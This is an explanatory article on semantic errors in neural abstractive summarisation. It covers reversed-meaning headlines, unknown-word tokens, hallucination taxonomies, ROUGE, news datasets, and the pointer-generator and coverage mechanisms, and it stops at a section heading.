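# Semantic errors in neural abstractive summarisation: reversed meaning, fluent nonsense, and the gap between fluency and faithfulness

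## How neural summarisers write and what counts as a semantic error

In neural abstractive summarisation, a neural network writes a shorter version of a text in new words. The output usually reads well, but it sometimes contains semantic errors, meaning that it says things the original text, the source, does not support. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a system that wrote headlines for news items. According to one item, broccoli sprouts contain a chemical that kills the bacteria responsible for most stomach cancer. The system's headline, "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria", is grammatical and on topic, and most of its words come from the source, but the source does not support it.

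Copying whole sentences from the source would have avoided this error. An extractive system builds its summary from passages of the source, while an abstractive system may use words and phrases that aren't in it. See, Liu and Manning (2017) note in *Get To The Point* that copying ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, and that most earlier work was extractive because abstraction was hard. Paraphrase and generalisation, however, require the abstractive approach. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), who were the first to apply modern neural networks to the task, give a successful example in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*. In their source sentence, the Russian defence minister calls for "the creation of a joint front for combating global terrorism", and their model's headline is "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". The headline replaces the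 minister with his country and "for combating" with "against", but preserves the meaning.

Rush and colleagues also define the two approaches formally, for a source of M words, a summary of N words and a vocabulary of V words. An abstractive system looks for the best-scoring sequence among all Vᴺ sequences of vocabulary words. An extractive system considers only the Mᴺ ways of filling the N places with words from the source. In their headline data, the average source sentence had 31 words and the average headline 8, and the headlines drew on some 69,000 different words. For a sentence and headline of average length, there are roughly 10¹² extractive candidates and 5 × 10³⁸ abstractive ones. An extractive system can still make semantic errors, because this definition lets it reorder the words it copies, and a new order can reverse who did what to whom.

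### The sequence-to-sequence model

The model behind these headlines came from machine translation. In its first form, an encoder network compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder network produced the translation from that vector. Translation quality dropped steeply as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced the single vector with attention, which computes a new weighted mixture of the source for each output word.

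The baseline summariser of See and colleagues is a typical version. Its encoder takes the source word by word, turns each word into a vector of numbers and passes over the sequence in both directions. The resulting state hᵢ for word i therefore carries information about the words on either side of it. The decoder has its own state, sₜ, which changes with every word it emits. Before output word t, the attention mechanism scores each source position against that state and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

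eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂sₜ + b)

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The model learns v, W₁, W₂ and b in training. The context vector, c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, is the weighted sum of the encoder states. Two further layers turn c and sₜ into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which had 50,000 entries in the main models of See and colleagues. In their illustration, high weights on the source words "victorious" and "win" lead the decoder to produce "beat" in "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", although "beat" does not occur in the source.

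The chosen word becomes the decoder's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model emits an end symbol. The model cannot choose a word outside its vocabulary, so it emits a placeholder called the unknown-word token, or UNK. Later models could copy the missing word from the source instead.

The probability of a whole summary y for a source x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

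Finding the summary with the highest product of word probabilities is a search problem. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, so it can miss the most probable summary when a probable first word has only improbable continuations. Beam search keeps K partial summaries. At each step it extends all of them by every word in the vocabulary, adds the logarithm of the new word's probability to each running total, and discards all but the best K. See and colleagues used a beam of 4, so with their vocabulary each step compares up to 200,000 extensions; Nallapati and colleagues used 5. The ranking depends only on the model's probabilities, so if the model gives a false sentence a higher probability than a true one, a wider beam makes the false sentence easier to find.

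Later summarisers replaced the recurrent networks of 2014–2017 with convolutional networks and then with the Transformer, which relies on attention throughout. Some, including those based on the GPT family of language models, have no separate encoder. They read the document followed by a prompt such as "TL;DR", and the text they generate next is the summary. These models also assign a probability to each possible next word.

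### The training loss

Training uses pairs of a source and a reference summary, which is a human-written summary or headline. For a reference with T words r₁, r₂ and so on, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to those words:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum small. A reference word that the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a word at 0.4 adds 0.92, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6.

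Suppose the source reports that a company's profit fell short of its forecast, and the reference headline is "Firm misses profit forecast". After "Firm", the model gives "misses" a probability of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 could go to "undershoots", which preserves the meaning, or to "beats", which reverses it. The loss for that word is 0.92 either way, because the formula uses only the probability of the reference word. The source x appears only as a condition on that probability, and no term tests whether a sentence the model might write is true to x.

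Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that such training "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". It does reward faithfulness indirectly, because a model that uses the source predicts the reference better than one that ignores it. Rush and colleagues measured this as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between. Their language model had a perplexity of 145.9 without access to the source and 27.1 with attention over it.

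Most of that gain did not depend on word order, though. Rush and colleagues also tried a bag-of-words encoder, which averages the vectors of the source words and ignores their order, and it reached a perplexity of 43.6. On the logarithmic scale of the loss, this is about 70% of the total improvement. For these small models, at least, training mostly rewarded knowing which words the source contained and gave far less reward for knowing how they related to each other, so a model can do well in training and still mix up who killed whom.

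During training, the decoder receives the previous word of the reference summary as input, but in use it receives the previous word of its own output. One wrong word can therefore affect every word after it.

### Fluency, faithfulness and factuality

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a summary is to someone who has not seen the source. Faithfulness, which many papers call factual consistency, is whether the source supports everything in the summary. Factuality is whether the summary's claims are true, whatever the source contains.

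A summary can be factual without being faithful to its source. A BBC article in the study by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's own one-sentence summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the year appears nowhere in the article, so that detail is unfaithful. A true statement can even contradict its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but wrong, when it repeats its source's mistake.

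Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a summary adds accurate information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions where they make a better summary, since human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, say that summarisation has a very low tolerance for them, because nobody can verify them from the source. Faithfulness is easier to test than factuality, because it requires only the source and the summary, not an outside authority on what is true.

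### Kinds of semantic error

The examples in the table are invented. They are all faulty headlines for one source sentence: "Riverton council on Monday rejected Mayor Adeyinka's plan to close the town library."

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning inversion | The reverse of the source's claim, through swapped roles, a lost negation or an opposite verb | Council approves mayor's plan to close library |
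| Meaning drift | An altered claim that is not the reverse, for example a broader one or one about the wrong person | Council rejects all of mayor's plans |
| Nonsense sentence | Output with no coherent meaning to compare with the source | Council the library of plan is mayor Monday |
| Unknown-word token | The placeholder UNK where a word outside the vocabulary belongs | Council rejects UNK's plan to close library |
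| Intrinsic hallucination | Content that misrepresents information in the source | Council rejects plan for Monday library closure |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Content that the source neither supports nor contradicts | Council rejects library closure after parents protest |

The categories overlap because inversion and drift describe what happened to the meaning, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe where the wrong content came from. The summary in which the council approves the plan is both an inversion and an intrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues, who brought the intrinsic/extrinsic pair into the study of summarisation, define a hallucination as any span of words that the source does not support. This excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source.

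Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently. Maynez and colleagues call a span intrinsic if it takes terms from the source and misuses them. They count "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic. One of their systems produced the phrase from the Goldsmith article, which mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not establish that he ever held it. Ji and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source, so the same phrase would be extrinsic under their definition.

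Even with a fixed definition, individual errors can be hard to classify. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) discuss a faulty summary of a report on an Italian earthquake, in which the quake kills at least seven people and injures more than 100. They classify the casualties as extrinsic because, in their view, the source is neutral about them. But the source states that there were "no immediate reports of injuries or damage", so an annotator could reasonably say that the summary contradicts it.

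In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) split an output into separate claims and mark each one true, false or unknown against a chosen "reference world", which for a summary is the source. The output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. In their example, an invented company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses analysts' expectations. The summary gives the revenue correctly but reverses the source's meaning by saying the company exceeded expectations. It also says the chief executive praised a strong performance. Under this definition, a claim marked unknown does not make an output hallucinated, although Maynez and colleagues would count an unsupported addition as a hallucination.

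"Extrinsic" now has a second meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* applies it to content with no basis in the model's training data, so an extrinsic hallucination rate from 2025 may measure something different from one published in 2020. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

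### ROUGE

For two decades the usual score for a summary has been ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a candidate summary shares with a reference summary. Lin, in *ROUGE*, published the formulas in 2004. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

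R = LCS/m,  P = LCS/n,  ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where β sets the weight of recall R against precision P. With β = 1 the formula becomes 2RP/(R + P), the F1 score. Later papers usually report F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as well, because recall alone favours long summaries.

Lin compares two candidate summaries, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each shares three of the four reference words, so both have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75. Each also shares one of the three reference word pairs, "the gunman", so both have a ROUGE-2 score of 0.33. Only ROUGE-L separates them, with 0.75 for the first and 0.50 for the second. None of these formulas includes the source text, so a high score doesn't prove that a summary is faithful to it.

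### Three news collections

Rush and colleagues made about four million training pairs from Gigaword, an archive of about 9.5 million news articles. Each pair uses an article's first sentence as the source and its headline as the reference. They replaced every digit with # and every word that occurred fewer than five times with UNK, so the training headlines contain UNK.

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs articles from the two outlets' websites with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them. Nallapati and colleagues adapted it in 2016 from a question-answering dataset. Its 286,817 training articles average 766 words, and their summaries average 53 words in three or four sentences.

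*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which is removed from the source text, so the source lacks any fact that the journalist stated only there.

The collections differ most in abstractiveness, the distance between a summary's wording and the source's. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the source, compared with 17% for both CNN and Daily Mail. For word pairs, the shares were 83% for XSum and about 54% for the other two. Copying the opening of the article gave a ROUGE-1 score of 29 on CNN and 41 on Daily Mail, but only 16 on XSum.

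In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) took 50 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum and found that new words made up 17% of the summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and 39% in XSum. They also ran existing summarisers on the articles. A model trained on CNN/Daily Mail took 97% of its words from the source even on XSum articles, compared with 68% for a model trained on XSum.

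## Headlines that reversed the source, 2015–2016

The first neural abstractive summarisers generated headlines for news articles, and the papers that introduced these systems include some failed examples alongside the successful ones. Many of the failed headlines have the right people, places and events but the wrong relations between them, and a few mean the opposite of the source.

### Two headline generators

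ABS (attention-based summarisation), a 2015 model by Rush and colleagues, reads the first sentence of an article and writes a headline of about eight words. To choose each word, it adds two scores. A small neural language model scores every word in the vocabulary by how well it follows the previous five words of the headline, and an attention-based encoder scores it by how well it fits the source. The team trained both parts together on the four million Gigaword pairs. Before training, they removed pairs in which the headline shared no content word with the sentence, carried a byline or editing marks, or contained a question mark or colon, but none of these filters checked whether the sentence supported the headline.

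ABS could not reliably copy words that a headline needs, such as an unfamiliar name, so Rush's team also built ABS+. It combines the trained model's probability with four features of each candidate word. Three record whether the word occurs in the source, completes a pair of adjacent source words, or completes a run of three. The fourth records whether it reverses the order of two source words. The team tuned the weights of these features to raise the ROUGE score on a separate set of articles. ABS+ took 92% of its words from the source, compared with 85% for ABS. Nallapati and colleagues put the share at about 45% for headlines written by journalists.

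In 2016, Nallapati's team built sequence-to-sequence models with a recurrent encoder and decoder. Some took one opening sentence as input and others took two. The model that produced the failures below took two, along with each word's part of speech, a tag for names of people, places and organisations, and two statistics on word frequency. The team trained each model for six to eight days on 3.8 million Gigaword pairs, with headlines averaging about eight words. On the test sample from the 2015 paper, the basic one-sentence model scored 32.7 on ROUGE-1, against 29.8 for ABS+.

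### Wrong roles and wrong attachments

In one source sentence, the White House warns Iran of possible new sanctions after the UN nuclear watchdog reports that Tehran has begun sensitive nuclear work. ABS generated "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work". Apart from the ending of "warns", every word comes from the source, but Iran now gives the warning instead of receiving it. This is a meaning inversion through swapped roles. ABS+ generated "un nuclear watchdog warns iran of possible new sanctions". Iran receives the warning again, but the headline attributes it to the watchdog, which had only made a report, instead of the White House. This is a meaning drift, because the warning is real but its source is wrong.

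Another source is an announcement of a joint venture in Siberia between Gazprom, Russia's "gas and oil giant", and Chevron, a "us oil major". The ABS headline was "russian oil giant chevron set up siberia joint venture". This is also meaning drift, because the headline attaches Gazprom's modifier to Chevron and omits Gazprom. ABS+ avoided the error by naming only Gazprom.

In the third case, thousands of people in Kashmir attended a rally to welcome back a separatist leader who underwent cancer treatment in Mumbai. ABS summarised this correctly, but ABS+ wrote "thousands of kashmiris rally to welcome back cancer treatment". ABS+ replaced the object of "welcome back", the leader, with the object of "underwent". The claim is absurd but clear enough to compare with the source, so it counts as meaning drift and not as a nonsense sentence.

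All nine words of that headline occur in the source in the same order, and six of its eight pairs of neighbouring words are adjacent there too. The false claim arises at a single join, between "welcome back" and "cancer treatment", where the model dropped "a hardline separatist leader who underwent". An extractive system that only deletes words could have written the same headline. The copying features of ABS+ reward source words and short runs of them, so the headline scores well on both, and no feature tests whether two copied runs belong together.

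Rush and colleagues printed other errors of this kind without commenting on them. In one source, the Australian foreign minister, Stephen Smith, congratulates New Zealand's incoming prime minister, John Key. ABS+ produced "australian foreign minister congratulates smith new zealand as leader", which makes Smith the person congratulated instead of Key. The first example looks correct but changes the meaning slightly. In the source, an academic is released from a Tehran prison after an unnamed person posts bail. In the ABS headline, the academic leaves jail "after posting bail", which implies that the academic posted it.

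The headline "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria", from Nallapati and colleagues, reverses its source. According to the source, the sprouts contain a chemical that kills the bacteria responsible for stomach cancers that are often fatal. The headline omits the chemical and makes the bacteria the object of "contain". It also describes the bacteria as killing, when the source's main claim is that they are killed. "Deadly" alone is defensible, given the fatal cancers, but the full headline presents a food that protects people as one that endangers them. The chemical's name was outside the model's vocabulary, so the model received an unknown-word token in its place, which may have made the chemical easier to drop.

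A second source reports that Norway delivered a diplomatic protest to Russia, which had barred three Norwegian research expeditions from its waters. The headline was "norway grants diplomatic protest to russia". The nouns are in the right places, but granting a protest means accepting someone else's complaint. On that reading, Norway gives in to Russia and the headline reverses the source. A more charitable reader could take "grants" as clumsy wording for "gives", so the classification depends on the reader. The model may have swapped "delivers" for "grants" because both verbs take a giver, a thing and a recipient.

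In the last of the three, J.P. Morgan Chase's recovery from a run of losses depends on two men, who "may be considered for the top job someday". The model generated "j.p. morgan chase may be considered for top job". In this case of meaning drift, the model copied the verb phrase almost intact but made the bank its subject instead of the two men.

All of these errors misrepresent information in the source, so they are intrinsic hallucinations. Four of the headlines discussed so far also misuse a phrase that modifies something else: the description of Gazprom, and the relative clauses about the leader, the chemical and the two bankers.

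### How an attention model connects the right words wrongly

Researchers use the term "binding" for the linking of a word to its role or its modifier. A summariser must select important words and preserve their bindings, and attention helps much more directly with selection. Attention weights indicate which source words matter for the next output word, but no step in the computation assigns a word to a role such as "the one who warns".

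The encoder of ABS is especially weak in this respect. Let xᵢ be the vector of source word i, and let u be a vector that represents the last five words of the headline. Rush and colleagues define

aᵢ ∝ exp(xᵢᵀPu)

x̄ᵢ = (1/Q) Σ x_q, for q from i − Q to i + Q

enc = Σᵢ aᵢx̄ᵢ

where the model learns the matrix P in training and the weights aᵢ add up to one. Q is 2, so x̄ᵢ blends each word with up to two neighbours on either side. The weight aᵢ depends on the word itself and on the headline so far, but not on where the word stands in the sentence. The blend x̄ᵢ is a plain sum, which is the same in whatever order its words come.

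Under these equations, a source and its mirror image have exactly the same encoding. For example, each word in "police killed gunman" has the same weight and the same neighbours as it does in "gunman killed police", so enc is identical and ABS gives any headline the same probability for either source. Longer sentences are rarely exact mirror images of each other, and for them the encoder carries some information about which words are close together, but none about which of two neighbours comes first.

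The Iran sentence, which begins "the white house on thursday warned iran of", shows how this can mislead. The blend centred on "warned" covers "on", "thursday", "warned", "iran" and "of", so it includes Iran but not the White House, and the sum does not record that Iran comes after the verb. The language-model part of ABS uses only the headline so far, so if headlines that begin "iran warns of" are common in the training data, it will favour that continuation regardless of the source. This explanation fits the error, but Rush's team did not test it.

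The recurrent encoder of Nallapati and colleagues, by contrast, reads the words in order, so its state for "iran" can differ according to whether Iran gives or receives the warning. The decoder can use this information, but nothing in the model ensures that it does. Once the J.P. Morgan headline had begun with the bank's name, the continuation had to be prominent in the source and grammatical after a name, and "may be considered for top job" was both.

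### Which explanations researchers tested

Nallapati's team suggested that the recurrent encoder's richer view of each word's context "might explain" why their models had higher ROUGE scores than the earlier models. They did not test this by changing only the encoder. Even if they had, a higher ROUGE score would not have shown that the encoder prevented role errors.

Chopra, Auli and Rush (2016), in *Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave ABS a recurrent decoder and a new encoder, which adds a learned vector for each word's position and then combines each word with its neighbours in a way that depends on their order. To find out which part helped, they trained the same recurrent decoder with the old ABS encoder on a subset of Gigaword. Perplexity was 38 with the old encoder and 29 with the new one. They attributed the gain to the position information,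 but the new encoder also combined neighbouring words differently, so the experiment does not separate the two changes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts reference headlines, so the result does not show whether the new encoder made the model swap roles less often.

Their printed examples show errors in roles more directly. In one source, a football coach named Ferreira says the defender Pepe will miss the rest of the season. ABS+ produced "ferreira out for rest of season with knee injury", while the new model named the injured player correctly. In another, a think tank predicts slower growth in Toronto because of SARS, while the health authorities insist the illness is under control. The ABS+ headline was "think tank under control in canada 's largest city", and the new model again assigned the roles correctly.

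Better position information did not remove the problem, however. Chopra and colleagues also give a source in which a terror suspect who had been under a form of house arrest is on the run. Their new model produced "international terror suspect under house arrest", which they describe as having the opposite meaning of the input. The headline presented the content of the relative clause as the main statement. ABS+ did even worse on this source, producing a headline in which the British home secretary, John Reid, was under house arrest.

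If missing structure causes these errors, supplying it should reduce them. Takase, Suzuki and colleagues tested this with ABS in *Neural Headline Generation on Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016). They parsed each source sentence into a graph of its meaning, with labelled links connecting an action to its participants, and added an encoder for the graph. ROUGE-1 rose from 28.1 to 28.8 on a standard set of 500 news articles, and from 31.3 to 31.6 on the Gigaword test sample from 2015, where the difference was not statistically significant.

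Takase and colleagues did not count role errors, and their examples still link details to the wrong places. In one source, the Saudi crown prince leaves for an Islamic summit in Islamabad. Plain ABS moved the summit to Saudi Arabia, and the version with the meaning graph moved it to Riyadh, which the source does not mention. In another, Brooklyn is about to become "mainstream chic", but the version with the graph applied the phrase to New York City. The team attributed the small gain on Gigaword largely to parsing errors, since the test text contained many unknown-word tokens. On a fresh sample of 2,000 pairs, ROUGE-1 rose by a statistically significant half a point, so parsing quality may partly explain the small gain on the original test set.

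Two years later, *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Zhao and Liu, 2018) reported a similar reversal in a recurrent model with attention. A man suspected of murdering a prison director in Mozambique had escaped from police headquarters, but the model's headline was "mozambican man arrested for murder". In the source, two long descriptive phrases separate the man from the verb "escaped". Song's team suggested that such constructions may be too rare in the training data for a model to learn them, and that the model favours nearby words because it is not explicitly given the sentence's structure.

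To address the second cause, Song and colleagues gave the model information from a grammatical parse, such as each word's depth in the parse tree. ROUGE-2 on the test set rose from 17.5 to at most 17.7. They also asked people to rate faithfulness, but only for two of the parse-based models and the human headlines, so the ratings do not show whether the parse helped. Finally, they measured the share of grammatical relations that survive in the summary, but they counted a relation as preserved if both of its words appeared, so a headline with swapped roles would pass. Neither attempt to add structure therefore shows that structure prevents reversals.

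### Binding in later language models

Later language models are far larger and have better ways of linking words to their roles in a sentence, but researchers still find weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of sentences in four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", the reversed sentence, "the author saved the lawyer", was closer to the original in all four models than a passive paraphrase with the same meaning. Human raters judged the paraphrase to be closer.

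Closeness of this kind does not prove that a model has lost the role information, since shared word order can dominate the comparison. Denning and colleagues did find individual attention heads, the separate units that compute attention in a Transformer, that reliably distinguished the roles. They could test this only in BERT, a model from 2018, and left out models further trained on human feedback, which include most chatbots.

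Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine newer models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Earlier research found that models look up the answer by its position in the list. In a test with 20 groups of names and things, this mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle. To compensate, the models also used two other mechanisms, one that uses the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. Unlike ABS, these models therefore have several ways to keep track of who goes with what. Summaries still contain such errors, however. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for evaluating summaries of conversations by large language models, has a category for summaries that swap the speakers.

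### How common the errors were

Rush and colleagues concluded that their models were generally good at picking out key words, such as names and places, but were still far from human performance. They described the Iran headlines as reordering words "in syntactically incorrect ways", but both headlines are grammatical and only the roles are wrong. In a talk on the paper, they described the problem more precisely as "altering semantic roles".

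Nallapati and colleagues wrote that their model sometimes "misinterprets" a text, with comical results, and that it was still weak at capturing the meaning of complex sentences. They printed three good headlines and three poor ones, but added that "the good ones are far more prevalent than the poor ones". Chopra's team likewise called its difficult cases "somewhat rare". None of the three papers reports how often such errors occurred, and Cao and colleagues published a count only in 2017.

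The printed examples are not enough to estimate the missing error rate. At least six of the 22 ABS and ABS+ headlines in the 2015 paper clearly misstate the source, but the paper does not explain how the team chose the examples. Examples picked to illustrate strengths and weaknesses may have a much higher error rate than the full output, or a lower one. They also favour errors that are easy to notice, such as the bank that applies for its own top job, while few readers would notice that the academic in Tehran may not have posted the bail.

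The examples show that fluent reversals occurred in more than one kind of model and on ordinary news sentences. Publishing even examples of errors was unusual. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) examined 71 papers on text-generating systems from three conferences between 2010 and 2020. Only 29 mentioned any errors in the output, and only five analysed them systematically. They recommend a random sample of outputs as the least biased way to estimate how often a system fails.

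van Miltenburg and colleagues also warn that nobody can reliably tell from the output alone how an error came about. The J.P. Morgan headline might result from an encoder that lost track of the two men, from a decoder that ignored them, or from a training set with too few sentences of that shape, and the printed words would be the same in each case.

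## Unknown-word tokens, nonsense and copying, 2016–2017

The placeholder UNK marks a place in a summary where the model needed a word that its vocabulary lacked. In 2017, See and colleagues largely removed these gaps by letting their model copy words from the source. Copying also corrected many wrong words, but the model could still combine correct words incorrectly.

### Why models wrote UNK

A larger vocabulary requires more computation at each decoding step. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016), a paper on translation and summarisation, describes the usual compromise, in which developers keep only the most frequent words in the training text and replace all others with UNK. Expanding the vocabulary helps less and less, because most of the added words are rare, and a model learns little about a word that appears only a few times in the training text.

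The replacement affects both the article and the reference summary in a training pair. If an article is about a president with an unusual surname, UNK replaces the surname in both, and the training loss rewards the model for predicting UNK after "president". The model later outputs UNK in that position because it was a likely word there during training. All unknown words also share a single vector, so the model can distinguish two unknown people only by the words around them.

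Unknown-word tokens are a particular problem for news, where names are often rare and essential. In a talk on their paper, See and colleagues gave the example "UNK UNK was expelled from the dubai open chess tournament". The sentence is grammatical and contains nothing false, but it omits the player's name, Gaioz Nigalidze.

### Wrong words and nonsense

See and colleagues' baseline was the attention model described earlier, trained on CNN/Daily Mail. Their main example of its errors is its summary of a CNN article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election. According to the article, Buhari was confident that his administration could thwart "criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". All three sentences of the baseline's summary were faulty.

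In the first, "UNK UNK" is confident that his administration can "destabilize nigeria's economy". The two placeholders stand for Buhari's names, which were both outside the vocabulary. "Thwart" was in the vocabulary, but the model wrote an opposite verb, "destabilize", which reverses the meaning so that the new government seems to be planning the kind of harm it had promised to prevent.

The second sentence does contain "thwart", so the model could produce the word. But in this sentence the government will thwart "criminals and other nigerians", as if it opposed its own citizens. This is meaning drift, because the source refers only to people who contribute to instability.

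The third sentence, "he says the country has long nigeria and nigeria's economy", is nonsense. In the source, corruption "has long plagued nigeria", so the model may have started to copy this phrase and skipped "plagued".

Another article reports that the tennis player Andy Murray beat Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1. The baseline produced "andy murray beat UNK bedene 6-3, 6-4, 6-1". The article mentions Aljaz Bedene, a different player, because he had beaten Thiem earlier and was about to become British. "Thiem" was outside the vocabulary and "Bedene" was in it, which may explain the wrong opponent. The baseline also got the score wrong, turning the set that Murray lost into one that he won.

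The article adds that Murray wanted other British players to treat Bedene's "assimilation" as motivation. In the baseline's version, they "should use the maze of the world number 83". "Assimilation" was in the vocabulary but uncommon.

See and colleagues noticed that the baseline often replaced an uncommon word with a more common one, but they did not test why. One likely reason is that the model learned its word vectors from scratch and saw few examples of each rare word. It could then confuse a rare word with others that appear in similar contexts. For example, both "thwart" and "destabilize" fit after "will be able to" in political news, despite their nearly opposite meanings.

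The paper's appendix contains more errors by the same baseline:

| Source | Baseline summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern Munich beat Porto 6-1 | "porto beat bayern munich 2-0" | Meaning inversion, with a wrong score |
| Egypt's military announces a reshuffle of senior positions | The military announces "a u.n. peacekeeping force in northern sinai" | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Conservatives plan to double free childcare for 600,000 children | The plan covers "25 children" | Meaning drift through a wrong number |
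| New Zealand rugby player Francis Saili signs for Munster | A "dutch international francis UNK" signs for "the blues", his current club | Meaning drift and an unknown-word token |

See's team suggests that the peacekeepers came from the training data, where the model had probably learned to connect them with northern Sinai.

A larger vocabulary did not help. See and colleagues trained a second baseline with 150,000 words instead of 50,000, but training took almost nine days instead of less than five, and the ROUGE-1 score fell slightly, from 31.33 to 30.49. The larger vocabulary could supply some missing names but could not fix errors such as "destabilize", where the right word was already in the vocabulary.

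### The pointer-generator

See and colleagues' pointer-generator model can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. It uses the attention weights aᵢ for both. As in the baseline, these weights determine the context vector c, from which the model calculates the vocabulary probabilities P_vocab. They also serve directly as the probabilities of copying each source word.

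At each step, the model calculates a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two:

p_gen = σ(w₁ᵀc + w₂ᵀsₜ + w₃ᵀdₜ + b′)

Here sₜ is the decoder's state, dₜ is the vector of its latest input word, and the model learns w₁, w₂, w₃ and b′ in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The final probability of a word w is

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ

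where the sum covers every position i at which w occurs in the source. For a name outside the vocabulary, P_vocab is zero, but the second term still lets the model write it. For a word that is absent from the source, the second term is zero. Only a word missing from both remains out of reach. The change added just 1,153 parameters to a model of 21.5 million.

Suppose the decoder has written "his administration is confident it will be able to". With invented numbers, say the vocabulary part gives "thwart" a probability of 0.01 and "destabilize" 0.05. The attention weight on "thwart" in the source is 0.6, "destabilize" does not occur there, and p_gen is 0.2.

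| Word | Generated | Copied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| thwart | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.482 |
| destabilize | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.01 |

Without copying, "destabilize" would be five times as likely as "thwart", but with copying, "thwart" is 48 times as likely as "destabilize". With these numbers, "destabilize" would be the more likely word only if p_gen rose above about 0.94.

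Nallapati and colleagues had already given a summariser a pointer in 2016, but they trained it to copy only rare words and names. Such a pointer could have supplied "Buhari" but would not have been trained to copy an ordinary verb such as "thwart". See and colleagues let their model learn when to copy. The training loss is the same except that it uses the new P(w), so it rewards copying whenever the next reference word occurs in the source.

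### Repetition and coverage

The pointer-generator often repeated itself. Its summary of the article about Porto was a single sentence, written three times, about a striker who looked perplexed by the fans' warm reception. A repeated sentence can be faithful, so repetition is not in itself a semantic error, but it takes up space the summary needs for other information.

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the decoder relies too heavily on the last few words it has written. If those words and the attention weights are nearly the same as they were a sentence earlier, the most probable continuation will be too, and the model can enter a loop.

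To prevent this, See and colleagues adapted a mechanism from machine translation called coverage. The model keeps a running total Cᵢ of the attention that each source position has received in all previous steps. This total becomes an additional input to the attention score:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂sₜ + w_C Cᵢ + b)

Training also adds a penalty for returning to the same place. If rₜ is the next reference word, the loss for step t is

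lossₜ = −log P(rₜ) + λ Σᵢ min(aᵢ, Cᵢ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, take a source of three words with coverage of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 after the first step. If the next attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the model is mostly looking at the first word again, and the sum is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it has moved on to the third word, and the sum is only 0.2. The sum can never exceed 1, because the attention weights add up to 1.

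When See and colleagues supplied coverage only as an input, without the penalty, the model repeated itself as much as before. They added both the coverage input and the penalty at the end of training, for 3,000 further steps with λ = 1, which took about two hours. The rate of repeated phrases then fell to about the level of the reference summaries.

### Higher scores, mostly from copying

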